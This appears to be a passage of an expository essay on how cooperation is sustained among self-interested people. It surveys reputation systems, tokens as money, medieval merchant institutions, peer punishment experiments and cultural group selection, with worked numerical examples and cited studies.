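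*Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) studies a cruder rule, which counts a person's recorded defections and gives that person a permanent bad record once the count reaches a fixed limit. If the limit is too low, recording errors eventually give nearly everyone a bad record, and if it is too high, people with clean records can cheat safely for years. With g at 0.5 and l at 2.5, the best such rule gets about 71 percent of people to cooperate when lives are long and errors are rare. The paper uses animals mobbing a predator as an example of when l may well be larger than g, since an animal that attacks alone runs a much greater risk than one that attacks with others.

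A record that also lists how each partner behaved solves the problem. Defection then counts as an offence only if the partner cooperated. Clark and colleagues proved that this much information, with nothing about the partners' own earlier partners, can support nearly full cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma (the two-player form of a social dilemma). The result holds if people live long enough and errors are rare enough.

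The other solution is to let people walk away. If either side can call off a deal, and both then get less than they would by cooperating, a record of each person's own acts is enough. Nobody gains by walking away from an honest partner, so only cheating needs to count against a person's record. This fits ordinary trade, where a buyer can refuse a seller with bad reviews. Walking away doesn't help with shared projects such as the flood wall.

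On eBay, users can see how a seller has behaved but not how the seller's past partners behaved. On Airbnb, they can see both. The law merchant's list seems closer to eBay's records, since it contains only a trader's own unpaid judgments, but it also indirectly reflects how the trader's partners behaved. The judge awards damages only to honest plaintiffs, so a trader who cheats a known cheat gets no mark.

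Clark and colleagues leave open where the records come from. They note that people who have to report only their partner's behaviour have no reason to lie, because the report doesn't affect their own record. But selfish people have no reason to file a report unless they gain from it, as victims do when they collect damages under the law merchant.

### Tokens

Money can partly replace a record of what people have done. Someone who holds a coin has probably helped somebody, and a stranger can check the coin without knowing who was helped. The economist Narayana Kocherlakota titled a 1998 paper *Money Is Memory*.

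Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013), in *Money and Trust among Strangers*, tested this with 448 students at Purdue University. The students met in anonymous pairs, where one could help the other by giving up 6 points so that the receiver gained 12. Roles changed over time, and so did partners in groups larger than two. Half of the sessions also had optional tokens with no cash value. A receiver with a token could offer it in exchange for help.

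*Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2020) reports how often students in groups of different sizes helped each other. In principle, they didn't need tokens to cooperate, because they could see how much their group was cooperating and full cooperation was an equilibrium at every group size.

| Group size | Helped, without tokens | Helped, with tokens, when the receiver had one |
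|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.7% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 34.2% | 47.9% |
| 32 | 28.5% | 51.7% |

Without tokens, cooperation fell steadily as groups grew, but it stayed at about half when tokens were available. Pairs did better without tokens, presumably because two people who keep meeting can return each other's favours.

The last column overstates the benefit of money because it leaves out meetings in which the receiver had no token. These made up 39.5 percent of meetings in groups of four. Across all group sizes, people helped in only 13.9 percent of such meetings, compared with 45.6 percent in the sessions without tokens. If the 13.9 percent rate held in groups of four, tokens lowered their overall cooperation to about 39 percent. The same assumptions give about 37 percent in groups of 32, which is still higher than the 28.5 percent without tokens. So money seems to have helped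 most in the largest groups, while making people less willing to help without getting a token in return.

A later experiment avoided most of this problem by having people alternate strictly between giving and receiving, with one token for each person due to receive first. In groups of eight, cooperation in the last of five games was 47.1 percent without tokens and 71.9 percent with them, counting every meeting. Bigoni and colleagues then gave everyone five tokens at the start, ten times the original total, and cooperation fell to 14.6 percent. People already had more tokens than they expected to be able to spend, so they had little reason to earn another. For money to work as a record, someone has to keep it scarce.

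Tokens help because the penalty for refusing to help falls on the person who refuses. Someone who turns down a token has nothing to offer when they need help themselves, so nobody else has to punish them. Two people can also trade tokens for help even if the rest of the group doesn't, whereas a norm of free giving needs almost everyone to follow it. In another of these experiments, participants who helped less than 40 percent of the time earned less with tokens than without them.

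But the computer in the laboratory enforced every exchange, which coins can't do. When both people agreed to an exchange, it moved the token and the help at the same moment, so nobody could take the help and keep the token. Nobody could forge or steal tokens either. The experiment therefore shows how money replaces a memory of past favours, but it doesn't show how selfish people would come to respect one another's property.

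### Traders that don't think

In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder reported on markets whose traders lacked even the motive to gain. The traders were "zero-intelligence" programs. Each buyer bid a random amount between nothing and what the item was worth to it, and each seller asked for a random amount between its cost and a fixed ceiling. A trade took place whenever a bid met an asking price. These markets captured close to 100 percent of the possible gains from trade.

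The random traders did well because a buyer that values an item at 100 will, on average, bid more than one that values it at 50, so it is more likely to trade. Sellers with low costs have a similar advantage. And since no program could trade at a loss, every trade produced some gain. When Gode and Sunder allowed trades at a loss, the random traders wasted more of the possible gains.

Some of the efficiency came from details of the set-up. The result depends heavily on the rule that each trade cancelled all outstanding bids and offers, which gave every trader a fresh draw. *Zero is Not Enough*, which tested traders with a simple form of learning, argued that the original findings were artefacts of the experiment and that traders must be slightly cleverer for their markets to behave like markets of human traders.

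The programs, though, couldn't take goods without paying, deliver something worse than they had promised or bid money they didn't have, and these limits matter most for cooperation. A later paper, *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient* (Gode and Sunder, 1997), attributed the efficiency to the rules of the market "when individuals remain within the confines of these rules". Good rules can make up for a lack of intelligence among traders who obey them, but the experiment doesn't explain why selfish traders would obey. Intelligence may make that problem worse, since a clever trader is better at finding ways to cheat.

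### What medieval merchants did

Historians disagree about whether medieval merchants enforced their own contracts. Milgrom and colleagues drew on the fairs of Champagne, in what is now France. These fairs were the centre of international trade in western Europe around 1200. Merchants didn't have to look up every partner, because the fair's authorities controlled who could enter, and anyone inside had presumably paid any judgments against them.

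In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2012) concluded that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, not private judges or merchants' associations. In a column that the website Naked Capitalism (2015) republished, Ogilvie mentioned a public court that operated throughout each fair. Almendares (2025), reviewing the 1990 paper for the blog Truth on the Market, noted that some researchers question whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code.

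Milgrom and colleagues had allowed that the judge might be a local official, and their model works the same way whoever appoints him, provided he doesn't need the power to seize people or goods. If the courts at Champagne often used that power, the fairs are poor evidence that a list of unpaid judgments can sustain trade on its own, though the model's logic still holds.

The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, are a second test. Many of their letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. They sold goods in distant ports through agents, who had plenty of chances to embezzle. The economic historian Avner Greif argued that the traders formed a coalition whose members hired one another and refused to hire any agent who had cheated one of them. On his account, each merchant had a selfish reason to join the boycott. Agents stayed honest to protect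 their jobs and future prospects. A known cheat had fewer prospects to lose because nobody else would hire him, so an employer would have to pay him more to keep him honest.

In a separate 2012 paper, Edwards and Ogilvie replied that none of Greif's examples showed that such a coalition existed. They wrote that the traders had webs of trusted associates but also went to court to enforce agreements with their agents, much as European merchants did. Greif answered the same year that many of the lawsuits they cited had nothing to do with long-distance trade, and that the legal system played only a marginal part in keeping agents honest.

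The shortage of lawsuits over trade somewhat supports Greif, but it can't settle the matter, because few merchants would need to sue if courts deterred embezzlement well. An effective threat of boycott would also leave few traces, because few agents would risk cheating. Both sides accept that reputation mattered, but they disagree about whether the whole community punished a cheat or only the people who knew him, and about how much the courts added. Neither case is a clear example of large-scale trade that survived on reputation alone.

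### When a market outgrows reputation

Even if Greif is right about the Maghribis, their methods may not have worked in a much larger market. The economist Avinash Dixit's *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (2003) models this limit with traders placed around a circle. They mostly meet people who live nearby, but they profit more from trading with distant people, who have more unusual things to offer. News of cheating is less likely to reach people farther away. Someone who cheats a neighbour will soon meet others who have heard about it, but someone who cheats a trader on the far side of the circle may never meet them.

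If the circle is small enough, news of cheating reaches enough people to keep everybody honest. Beyond a critical size, only traders who live close together stay honest with each other. Enlarging the circle further can shrink these honest neighbourhoods as well as add dishonest trade between them. People then meet distant strangers more often and deal less often with those who would have heard about their cheating, so they have less to lose by cheating.

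In a large enough world, outside enforcement such as courts can restore honest trade everywhere, because distant trade is valuable enough to justify the cost. Dixit found that worlds of intermediate size fare worst, since they are too large to rely on reputation and too small to justify the cost of courts. The critical size depends on how far news travels, how tempting cheating is and how much enforcement costs, so better records would allow a larger market to manage without courts.

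This is one reason growing markets might stop growing. A market can become too large for gossip to keep its members honest long before they would gain from paying for a court, and in the meantime further growth may leave them worse off.

### Who enforces against the enforcers

Dixit treated outside enforcement as something traders can buy. But a court or police force consists of agents with their own goals, who may prefer to take the money and do nothing. A second police force to watch the first would have the same problem. Enforcement therefore has to rest eventually on people who keep one another honest, unless some enforcers do their duty for its own sake.

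The economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky modelled such a chain in *Sustaining Cooperation* (2020). They compared community enforcement, in which ordinary people stop cooperating after somebody cheats, with specialised enforcement, in which particular agents can punish cheats directly, but at some loss to themselves. The enforcers benefit when ordinary people cooperate, and they lose some of that benefit if they fail to punish.

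Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that when enforcers can punish effectively, it is better to have them punish a cheat once while everyone else keeps cooperating. If the community also stopped cooperating, the enforcers would have less future cooperation to look forward to, and so less reason to take on the burden of punishing when they were needed. The community should stop cooperating only when enforcers neglect their duty. When enforcers are weak, however, the best arrangement does use community enforcement against ordinary cheats.

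With specialised enforcement, a million people need to know only whether a much smaller number of enforcers are doing their job, rather than whether each of the others has cheated. They also need to be able to withhold something the enforcers want, as the law merchant's customers do when they refuse to pay a bribe and withhold their fees.

This works as long as enforcers depend on voluntary payments. But an enforcer strong enough to collect a fine from a cheat may also be strong enough to tax everyone else, and people can't discipline it by withholding money it can simply take.

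## Punishment by peers

A group can do without a powerful enforcer if its members punish cheats themselves. No single member then has the power to tax the rest, but members must be willing to punish cheats even at a loss to themselves.

### What a fine costs

Suppose that in the four-player public-goods game three players each contribute all 20 of their tokens and the fourth keeps everything. Players can now fine one another, and each token a player spends on a fine takes three from the target. A fine of 15 is again enough to deter the fourth player, and it costs the one contributor who imposes it 5 tokens.

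| | Before the fine | After the fine | If the keeper then contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor who pays for the fine | 24 | 19 | 32 |
| Each of the other two contributors | 24 | 24 | 32 |
| Keeper | 44 | 29 | 32 |
| Group total | 116 | 96 | 128 |

If the fine works, each of the three contributors gains 8 tokens in every later round, whether or not they helped to pay for it. So a selfish contributor would rather let the others pay to punish cheats, which economists call second-order free-riding. If all three do this, nobody fines the keeper, and a keeper who foresees this won't be deterred.

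In a group of four that stays together, a selfish player might still pay to punish, because spending 5 tokens now can bring in 8 tokens in each later round. This incentive weakens as the group grows. In the hundred-player game, a player gains 19.68 tokens by keeping their tokens, so the fine has to be about 21 tokens, which costs the punisher 7. One more contributor is worth only 0.32 tokens a round to each of the others, so the punisher would need 22 rounds to recover the cost of reforming a single cheat. Among strangers who part after one round, the punisher recovers nothing.

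### People pay anyway

Fehr and Gächter suspected that people would punish others even when they didn't profit from it. In their version of the game, players saw what each group member had contributed and could then buy punishment points against one another. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for the round. The price rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten points.

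The 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some kept the same three partners throughout, while others got new partners at random each round. Even in the fixed groups, the screen listed the other players in a new order each round, so nobody could build a reputation or pursue a grudge. Everyone also knew which round would be the last. A selfish player would buy no punishment points in that round and, working backwards, none in any earlier round. On that reasoning, the option to punish should have made no difference.

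| Average contribution, out of 20 | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5 percent of the players in fixed groups contributed everything. Players who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others received 6.8 punishment points on average, which took away about two-thirds of their earnings. Contributions jumped as soon as a session switched to the rules with punishment, which suggests that many players expected others to punish them.

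In a second experiment, published in 2002, Fehr and Gächter made sure that no two players ever met twice, so punishing a free-rider could help only the strangers whom the free-rider met next. People were still willing to punish, and contributions again rose with punishment and fell without it. Fehr and Gächter attribute this willingness to anger at free-riders, which makes the threat of punishment believable even when punishing doesn't pay.

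Others doubt that people punish to uphold a norm. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) tested that theory against a rival, which holds that people punish to get better treatment for themselves in later dealings. In every test where the two theories made different predictions, subjects behaved as the rival theory predicted. If that theory is right, punishing a stranger may be a habit from ordinary life, where people usually meet again. On either account, the punishers had a motive or habit that a purely selfish agent would lack, so the results don't show that such agents would punish one another.

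### Choosing to be punishable

Fehr and Gächter's subjects had no say in whether their group allowed punishment. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let subjects choose in an experiment published in 2006. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes how 84 participants, in populations of 12, played for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, each participant joined either a group whose members could fine and reward one another or a group without sanctions, then played the public-goods game with the others in that group. Each token spent on a fine took three from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave its target one.

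At first only 37 percent chose the group with sanctions. They contributed 12.7 tokens, against 7.3 in the group without sanctions, but they spent so much on fines that they earned less on average. Free-riders in the group without sanctions earned the most, and in the second round more people tried free-riding there. Contributions in that group fell, while fines raised them in the group with sanctions. From the fifth round on, people who contributed a lot under sanctions earned more than free-riders outside. By the last round 93 percent had joined the group with sanctions, where they contributed 19.4 of their 20 tokens on average. The few who remained outside contributed little or nothing.

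A selfish player had good reason to move, but after moving, it was in their interest to contribute and leave the fining to others. Instead, 63 percent started fining as soon as they arrived. Gürerk takes this as a sign that newcomers conform to what the group already does. Towards the end, conforming also cost little, because hardly anybody was left to punish. High contributors who punished then earned less than 2 percent below those who didn't. Fines raised people's later contributions, but rewards had no clear effect.

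*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. In five of them, the results met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford only 64 percent of people had chosen sanctions by the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the group with sanctions didn't earn significantly more than the group without them. Valencia met the criteria, but people under sanctions there were still contributing only about 11 tokens at the end. The drift towards sanctions therefore seems reliable, at least in Europe, but it doesn't always lead to near-perfect cooperation. Other researchers have since adapted the experiment for language models.

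### Fining the contributors

The argument so far depends on people fining low contributors. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the four-player game with 1,120 students in 16 cities and found that many fined players who had contributed at least as much as they had themselves, which the paper calls antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but players in Muscat and Athens spent about as much on fining high contributors as on fining low ones.

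| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The 16 cities differed mainly in how much people fined contributors, and much less in how harshly they fined free-riders. The more people in a city fined contributors, the less people there contributed (a rank correlation of −0.90). In five of the cities, allowing punishment did not significantly change contributions.

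Revenge probably explains part of this. Players didn't know who had fined them, but a free-rider could guess it was a contributor, and people who had just paid a fine were more likely to fine contributors in the next round. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where people tolerated tax evasion and fare-dodging more and the rule of law was weaker. The participants were students from 16 cities, so it is hard to say what causes what. Still, the pattern suggests that peer punishment is a poor substitute for courts, since it worked best where the courts already worked well.

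It may help to have judges decide on the sanctions instead of the players. In later experiments by Fehr, antisocial punishment almost disappeared under this arrangement. But judges are themselves an institution, and the group then has to keep them honest.

### Outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012) that the experiments reveal something about people's preferences but don't explain how real communities cooperate. A punisher in a laboratory is anonymous, gives up a small fixed sum and goes home safely, whereas in a village the target or the target's brothers may hit back. Guala found very few people in the anthropological record who punished free-riders alone and at real sacrifice to themselves. Small societies mostly rely on gossip, ridicule and avoidance, which demand little of the punisher. When they turn to violence, they tend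 to agree on it first, so that no one person bears the burden or the blame.

Gächter replied that punishment is rare in the laboratory too, once people cooperate. An effective threat seldom has to be carried out, so we would expect little punishment even in a community that depended on it. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd had also reported what looks like large-scale punishment in 2011. They studied 88 raids by the Turkana, whose raiding parties include several hundred men, many of them strangers to one another. The community fined or beat men who deserted or showed cowardice.

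Gächter's reply seems right, since both sides expect punishment to be rare, but how people punish is more informative, and on that Guala has the stronger argument. The Turkana beat deserters together after a public discussion, which is closer to a simple court than to a student privately spending tokens to fine someone. Supporters of peer punishment had already moved in this direction. In 2010 Boyd, Gintis and Bowles published a model in which people punish a cheat only if enough others will join them, and each punisher loses less as more people take part.

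### When cheats are rare

Any form of punishment burdens the people who carry it out and not those who leave it to others, so we might expect punishers to die out. In 2003 Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson explained how they could survive. A contributor does worse than a cheat in the same group however many others contribute, but punishers do worse than non-punishing contributors only when there are cheats to punish.

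Their simulation had 128 groups and three types of people. Defectors contributed nothing. Contributors paid 0.2 towards a common good, and punishers paid the same 0.2 and also fined defectors. If y is the share of punishers in a group and d the share of defectors,

each defector loses 0.8 × y in fines

each punisher spends 0.2 × d on fining

Defectors therefore do worse than contributors once punishers make up more than a quarter of the group. Beyond that point, almost all remaining defections are mistakes, which the model sets at a rate of 2 percent, so a punisher gives up only about 0.004 a round to punish, a fiftieth of what it gives up to contribute.

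Even a weak force can offset a disadvantage that small, and in the model that force is competition between groups. In each period the groups pair off at random, and each pair has a 1.5 percent chance of a conflict in which the winner replaces the loser. The group with fewer defectors is more likely to win. On average, a group loses a conflict about once in 130 periods. People also copy others who earn more, and 1 percent of the people they might copy come from other groups.

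Without punishment, cooperation survived only in groups of roughly ten people or fewer. With it, cooperation remained common in groups of up to about a hundred, which is still far smaller than a city. Cooperation also needs help to get started, so the simulation begins with one group made up entirely of punishers. More migration between groups weakens the effect of punishment, and the effect disappears if the burden on punishers stays the same however few cheats there are. Fining may take no effort when nobody cheats, but checking on people usually does, so the model fits best where cheating is easy to see.

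Other models leave out conflict between groups. *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (Bowles and Gintis, 2003) simulates groups of about twenty people that expel shirkers instead of fining them. Contributors who never punish gradually crowd out the punishers. Selfish members then start to shirk and do better than those contributors, which allows punishers to return from elsewhere. In the long run, the population settles at roughly equal numbers of all three types, with a good deal of cooperation. No group destroys another, but some competition between groups remains, because a group that shrinks below six members breaks up and migrants from the fullest groups replace it.

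Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that people who punish modestly can gain back what they lose by punishing. Their punishers fine only some of the cheats they meet, and those they fine may start to contribute, as the keeper did in the example above. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Dienekes, 2005) reprints a summary of James Fowler's model, in which people can stay out of the joint project altogether. Punishers can then enter the population and always come to dominate it. There are therefore several ways punishers can survive, and we can't infer from people's fondness for punishing today which of them produced it.

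### Punishment can enforce anything

Selfish agents could avoid second-order free-riding by also punishing members who fail to punish. They would then need to punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, found that a single rule can cover the whole series: members expel for one round anyone who broke this rule in the last round. A member breaks it by cheating, by failing to expel a cheat, or by expelling someone who did nothing wrong.

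They proved that selfish players who are patient enough will follow the rule and cooperate in every round but the last, even if they know when the game will end. Without expulsion, players who knew the end date would cheat from the first round. Everyone cheats in the final round anyway, so the group loses nothing by expelling a member just before it. This makes the threat of expulsion believable in the next-to-last round, and so in all the earlier ones. But they assumed that voting to expel someone doesn't lower the voter's payoff, that one vote is enough, and that everybody sees who cheated and who voted. That last condition is harder to meet in larger groups.

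Boyd and Richerson reached a similar result for evolving populations in a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. They found two ways that punishment aimed only at cheats can overcome the limits they had found for reciprocity. First, if one person gains more from the group's cooperation than they lose by coercing everybody else, some people will punish out of self-interest while others free-ride on them. This becomes less likely as groups grow, since there are more people to coerce. Second, if most people cooperate, punish cheats and punish those who don't punish, and if the penalty is large enough, no other strategy can spread in a group of any size.

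"Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups" shows that peer punishment can also sustain rules that help no one. Suppose that a group of a hundred requires each member to burn 10 tokens a round. The others impose a 15-token fine on anyone who refuses and share the cost of imposing it. Anyone who doesn't pay their share gets the same fine. A member who alone refuses to burn tokens saves 10 and loses 15. A member who burns their tokens but won't help to fine someone who refuses saves about a twentieth of a token and also loses 15. The rule is therefore an equilibrium, even though it leaves every member 10 tokens poorer each round. The calculation works the same way if members contribute to a flood wall instead and the fine rises to 21 tokens, because the benefit to the group isn't part of it.

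Hirshleifer and Rasmusen likewise found that expulsion can enforce outcomes that leave everyone worse off. This may be why duelling lasted among men who would privately have been glad to see it end. A man who refused a challenge lost his standing, and a friend who stood by him might lose his too.

Peer punishment can therefore make a large group follow almost any rule it already has, provided that members can see who breaks it. This doesn't explain why a group would have a rule to build flood walls rather than a rule to burn tokens. Yet many human groups enforce rules that make them richer, so something else must favour the useful rules. One possibility is competition between groups, since a group that builds flood walls will tend to outlast one that burns its tokens.

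## Selection between groups

In a group that builds flood walls, anyone who leaves the work to others does better than the builders. Building can still spread through a whole population if groups that build outcompete the rest by a large enough margin, and biologists can calculate exactly how large that margin must be.

### The Price equation

Suppose two villages have a hundred people each, and everyone starts with 10 units. A villager who contributes to a common project gives up 1 unit and produces 3, which the whole village shares equally. 80 people contribute in the east village and 20 in the west. Each villager then leaves descendants or imitators in proportion to their payoff, and these behave as the villager did.

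| | East | West | Both villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share contributing at first | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Each contributor ends with | 11.4 | 9.6 | – |
| Each keeper ends with | 12.4 | 10.6 | – |
| Average payoff | 11.6 | 10.4 | 11 |
| Share contributing afterwards | 78.6% | 18.5% | 50.2% |

The share of contributors falls in both villages, because a keeper always ends up with 1 more than a contributor in the same village. But their share of the total population rises slightly, because the east village, where most contributors live, grows faster.

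In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that splits any such change into a part between groups and a part within them. For a project like this one, it becomes

w × Δp = (b − c) × V_between − c × V_within

Here p is the share of the population that contributes, Δp is the change in that share, and w is the average payoff. A contributor gives up c and produces b. V_between is the variance between villages, which is large when some villages are full of contributors and others have few. V_within is the average variance among people in the same village. Differences between villages help contributors because villages with more of them are richer, but differences within villages hurt them because they do worse than the keepers around them.

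Each village's share is 0.3 away from the overall share of 0.5, so V_between is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. V_within is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The right-hand side is 2 × 0.09 − 1 × 0.16 = 0.02. Dividing by the average payoff of 11 gives a rise of about 0.2 percentage points, as in the table.

Population geneticists use the symbol F_ST for the share of all variation that lies between groups. It is 0 when every group has the same mix of people and 1 when everyone within each group is alike but the groups differ. In the example it is 0.09 out of 0.25, or 0.36. Written with F_ST, the condition for contributing to spread is

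(b − c) × F_ST > c × (1 − F_ST)

The term c × F_ST appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

F_ST > c/b

The villages pass this test, since 0.36 is just above one-third. The four-player public-goods game would need much more sorting, with F_ST above 0.625, because each token produces only 1.6 for the group.

### Genes and culture

In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated F_ST between neighbouring countries, using the World Values Survey, an international poll of beliefs and attitudes, for culture and published genetic data for genes. The averages were roughly 0.08 for culture and 0.005 for genes. A cultural habit of contributing could therefore spread if its benefit was more than 12.5 times the contributor's loss, while a genetic tendency to contribute would need a benefit more than 200 times the loss. In *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, Khan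 used the medians instead and found that the group's gain, minus the contributor's loss, had to be more than 14 times that loss for culture and about 310 times for genes.

The genetic figure is so low because people move and marry across borders. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, note that groups larger than families rarely stay genetically distinct unless very few people migrate between them. This is the main reason most biologists doubt that humans evolved a genetic tendency to self-sacrifice through competition between large groups.

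The comparison makes culture look promising only under several assumptions. The cultural figure averages answers to many survey questions, and a habit of contributing may vary more or less between countries than those answers do. Bell and his co-authors conceded that modern neighbours might not resemble the populations of the last Ice Age. Richer groups must also be able to grow at the expense of poorer ones. If each village's land fixes how many people can live there, the east village's prosperity will not increase its population.

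The condition also assumes that every contribution adds the same amount, whatever others do. This assumption fails in some dilemmas where a group does best with a mixture of behaviours. Beheim and Bell (2024) show in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* that a larger F_ST can then make the group-beneficial behaviour less likely to spread. Suppose each village needs both farmers and guards. Sorting people into one village of farmers and another of guards would raise F_ST to 1 and leave both villages worse off.

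Even when all these assumptions hold, the benefit must be 12.5 times the cost, and few common projects return that much. Competition between groups is a more plausible explanation where something else, such as fines for people who don't contribute, has already brought c close to zero. If each member does better by following the rule, even small differences between groups are enough for the more useful rule to spread.

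On this view, competition between groups selects among rules that are already equilibria within their groups, so it does not require anyone to sacrifice themselves. This selection explains why some rules prevail over others, which enforcement alone cannot explain because it can sustain useless rules too.

### How groups stay different

Moving people between the two villages can reverse the result. If people drawn at random from the whole population replaced a tenth of each village and kept their old habits, F_ST would fall from 0.36 to 0.29, which is below one-third, so contributing would decline. Contributing can last only if something keeps the villages different, because even without migration, keepers always do better than contributors in the east village and would eventually take it over.

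Newcomers can change their habits, though not their genes, and if they adopt whatever most villagers do, the villages stay as different as before. Richerson and Henrich (2012) argue in *Tribal Social Instincts and the Cultural Evolution of Institutions* that copying the majority is often sensible for an individual because it pools many people's experience. A newcomer who doesn't know which local berries are safe does well to eat what everyone else eats. The same habit would lead the newcomer to contribute in the east village but not in the west village.

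It is less clear that people conform when they can see that conforming doesn't benefit them. In *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2014) acknowledge that experimental subjects tend to copy successful people when they know who is successful, and the majority when they don't. In a public-goods game, the group member who earns the most is a free-rider. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West reported in 2017 that players who could see one another's earnings learned to contribute less.

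Punishment maintains differences between groups more reliably, because it makes following the local rule the profitable behavior to copy. A newcomer who keeps their tokens in a village that fines people for doing so soon has a reason to stop. Fines can enforce almost any rule, so villages with different histories may end up enforcing quite different rules, and competition between villages can then select among them.

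Rules can also be hard to borrow. Richerson and colleagues point out that outsiders seldom see how all of a society's rules fit together, and that nobody can try out a court or a marriage system alone. Differences in dialect and dress help keep groups' behaviour different by showing people whom to copy. Even two ethnic groups in the same village can behave very differently. In one Tanzanian village, researchers asked people to divide a sum of money with a partner who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The Sukuma made some of the highest average offers on record, while their Pimbwe neighbours made quite low ones. The Sukuma also had an elaborate system of village government that the Pimbwe lacked.

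### Conquest, migration and imitation

Cultural group selection is the spread of learned norms and institutions through competition, migration or imitation between groups. A group's norms may spread because it conquers its neighbours or has more children than they do. The Comanche of North America absorbed captives, whose families became Comanche within a generation or two. Among Protestant churches in the twentieth-century United States, differences in birth rates explained most of the shift in membership, much more than conversion did.

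People may also leave groups that work badly for ones that work well. In Gürerk's experiment, nearly everyone ended up in the group with fines, and the other emptied without any conflict between the two groups.

Imitation can spread an institution even faster, because it doesn't require anyone to move or die. Richerson and colleagues use the synthetic dye industry as an example of both competition and imitation. British firms came first, but German firms hired university-trained chemists, set up the first industrial research laboratories and dominated the world market by 1900. British and American firms, universities and governments copied the German approach on a large scale only after organised research had proved valuable in the Second World War.

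A group often cannot copy another group's rule one person at a time. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) illustrates this with two imaginary populations of herders. One forbids stealing livestock from anybody who follows the same rule, while the other forbids stealing only from relatives. The population with the wider rule loses less to theft and should grow at the other's expense. But a herder in the other population gains nothing by adopting the wider rule alone, because his neighbours would still steal from him. To benefit, he has to move to the first population, or most of his neighbours have to switch with him.

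When a group's members do switch rules together, they may have agreed to it because each expected to gain. Imitation is then hard to distinguish from bargaining over rules.

### Wars in New Guinea

Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson asked in 1995 how fast selection between groups could work through conquest. They searched early ethnographers' reports from New Guinea, where small communities fought often, for groups that had ceased to exist. Most of these groups had scattered rather than been exterminated. After years of conflict had weakened them, they suffered a sharp defeat, and their members took refuge with friends and relatives elsewhere.

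Five of the studies had enough detail to estimate how often this happened. From those rates, Soltis and his co-authors calculated that a single trait that helped groups survive would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups in a region.

At that pace, ten to twenty such traits could spread one after another in ten thousand years, or more if several spread together. Richerson and colleagues consider this consistent with the gradual growth of societies since farming began. But it is far too slow to explain institutions that appeared and spread within a century or two, which must have spread by imitation, migration or deliberate design. The calculation also shows only that groups disappeared often enough for traits to spread this way, without identifying a trait that actually spread because the groups without it broke up.

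### Herders in Kenya

Handley and Mathew tested a more specific prediction. If competition between groups shapes norms, people should feel obliged to help others within the groups that compete as units, and those groups should differ most in culture.

The researchers worked with the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, four herding peoples of northern Kenya who compete for pasture, water and livestock. They asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 statements about norms on matters such as crime, family life and raiding, and used the answers to calculate F_ST. Participants also judged 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing an animal. Depending on the version, the stranger came from the same clan, another clan of the same people, or a different people.

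| Groups compared | Cultural F_ST | Benefit needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clans, or territorial sections of the Turkana | 0.002 to 0.058 | 17 to 500 |
| Different peoples | 0.087 to 0.215 | 5 to 11 |

The last column applies the condition F_ST > c/b to Handley and Mathew's measurements. It suggests that competition should favour norms that benefit a whole people much more readily than norms that benefit one clan against another. Participants' answers fitted this pattern. When F_ST between the two groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that they would approve of helping fell by nearly half.

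Norms about raiding predicted the answers best. In one Turkana area, cattle raids account for about half of all deaths among adult men, yet the prevailing norms encourage raids on other peoples while forbidding them against almost a million fellow Turkana. Handley and Mathew argue that self-interested rule-making can't easily explain this, because herders would also gain from peace with their other neighbours. Competition between peoples can explain it, because it would favour rules that helped a people take and hold pasture.

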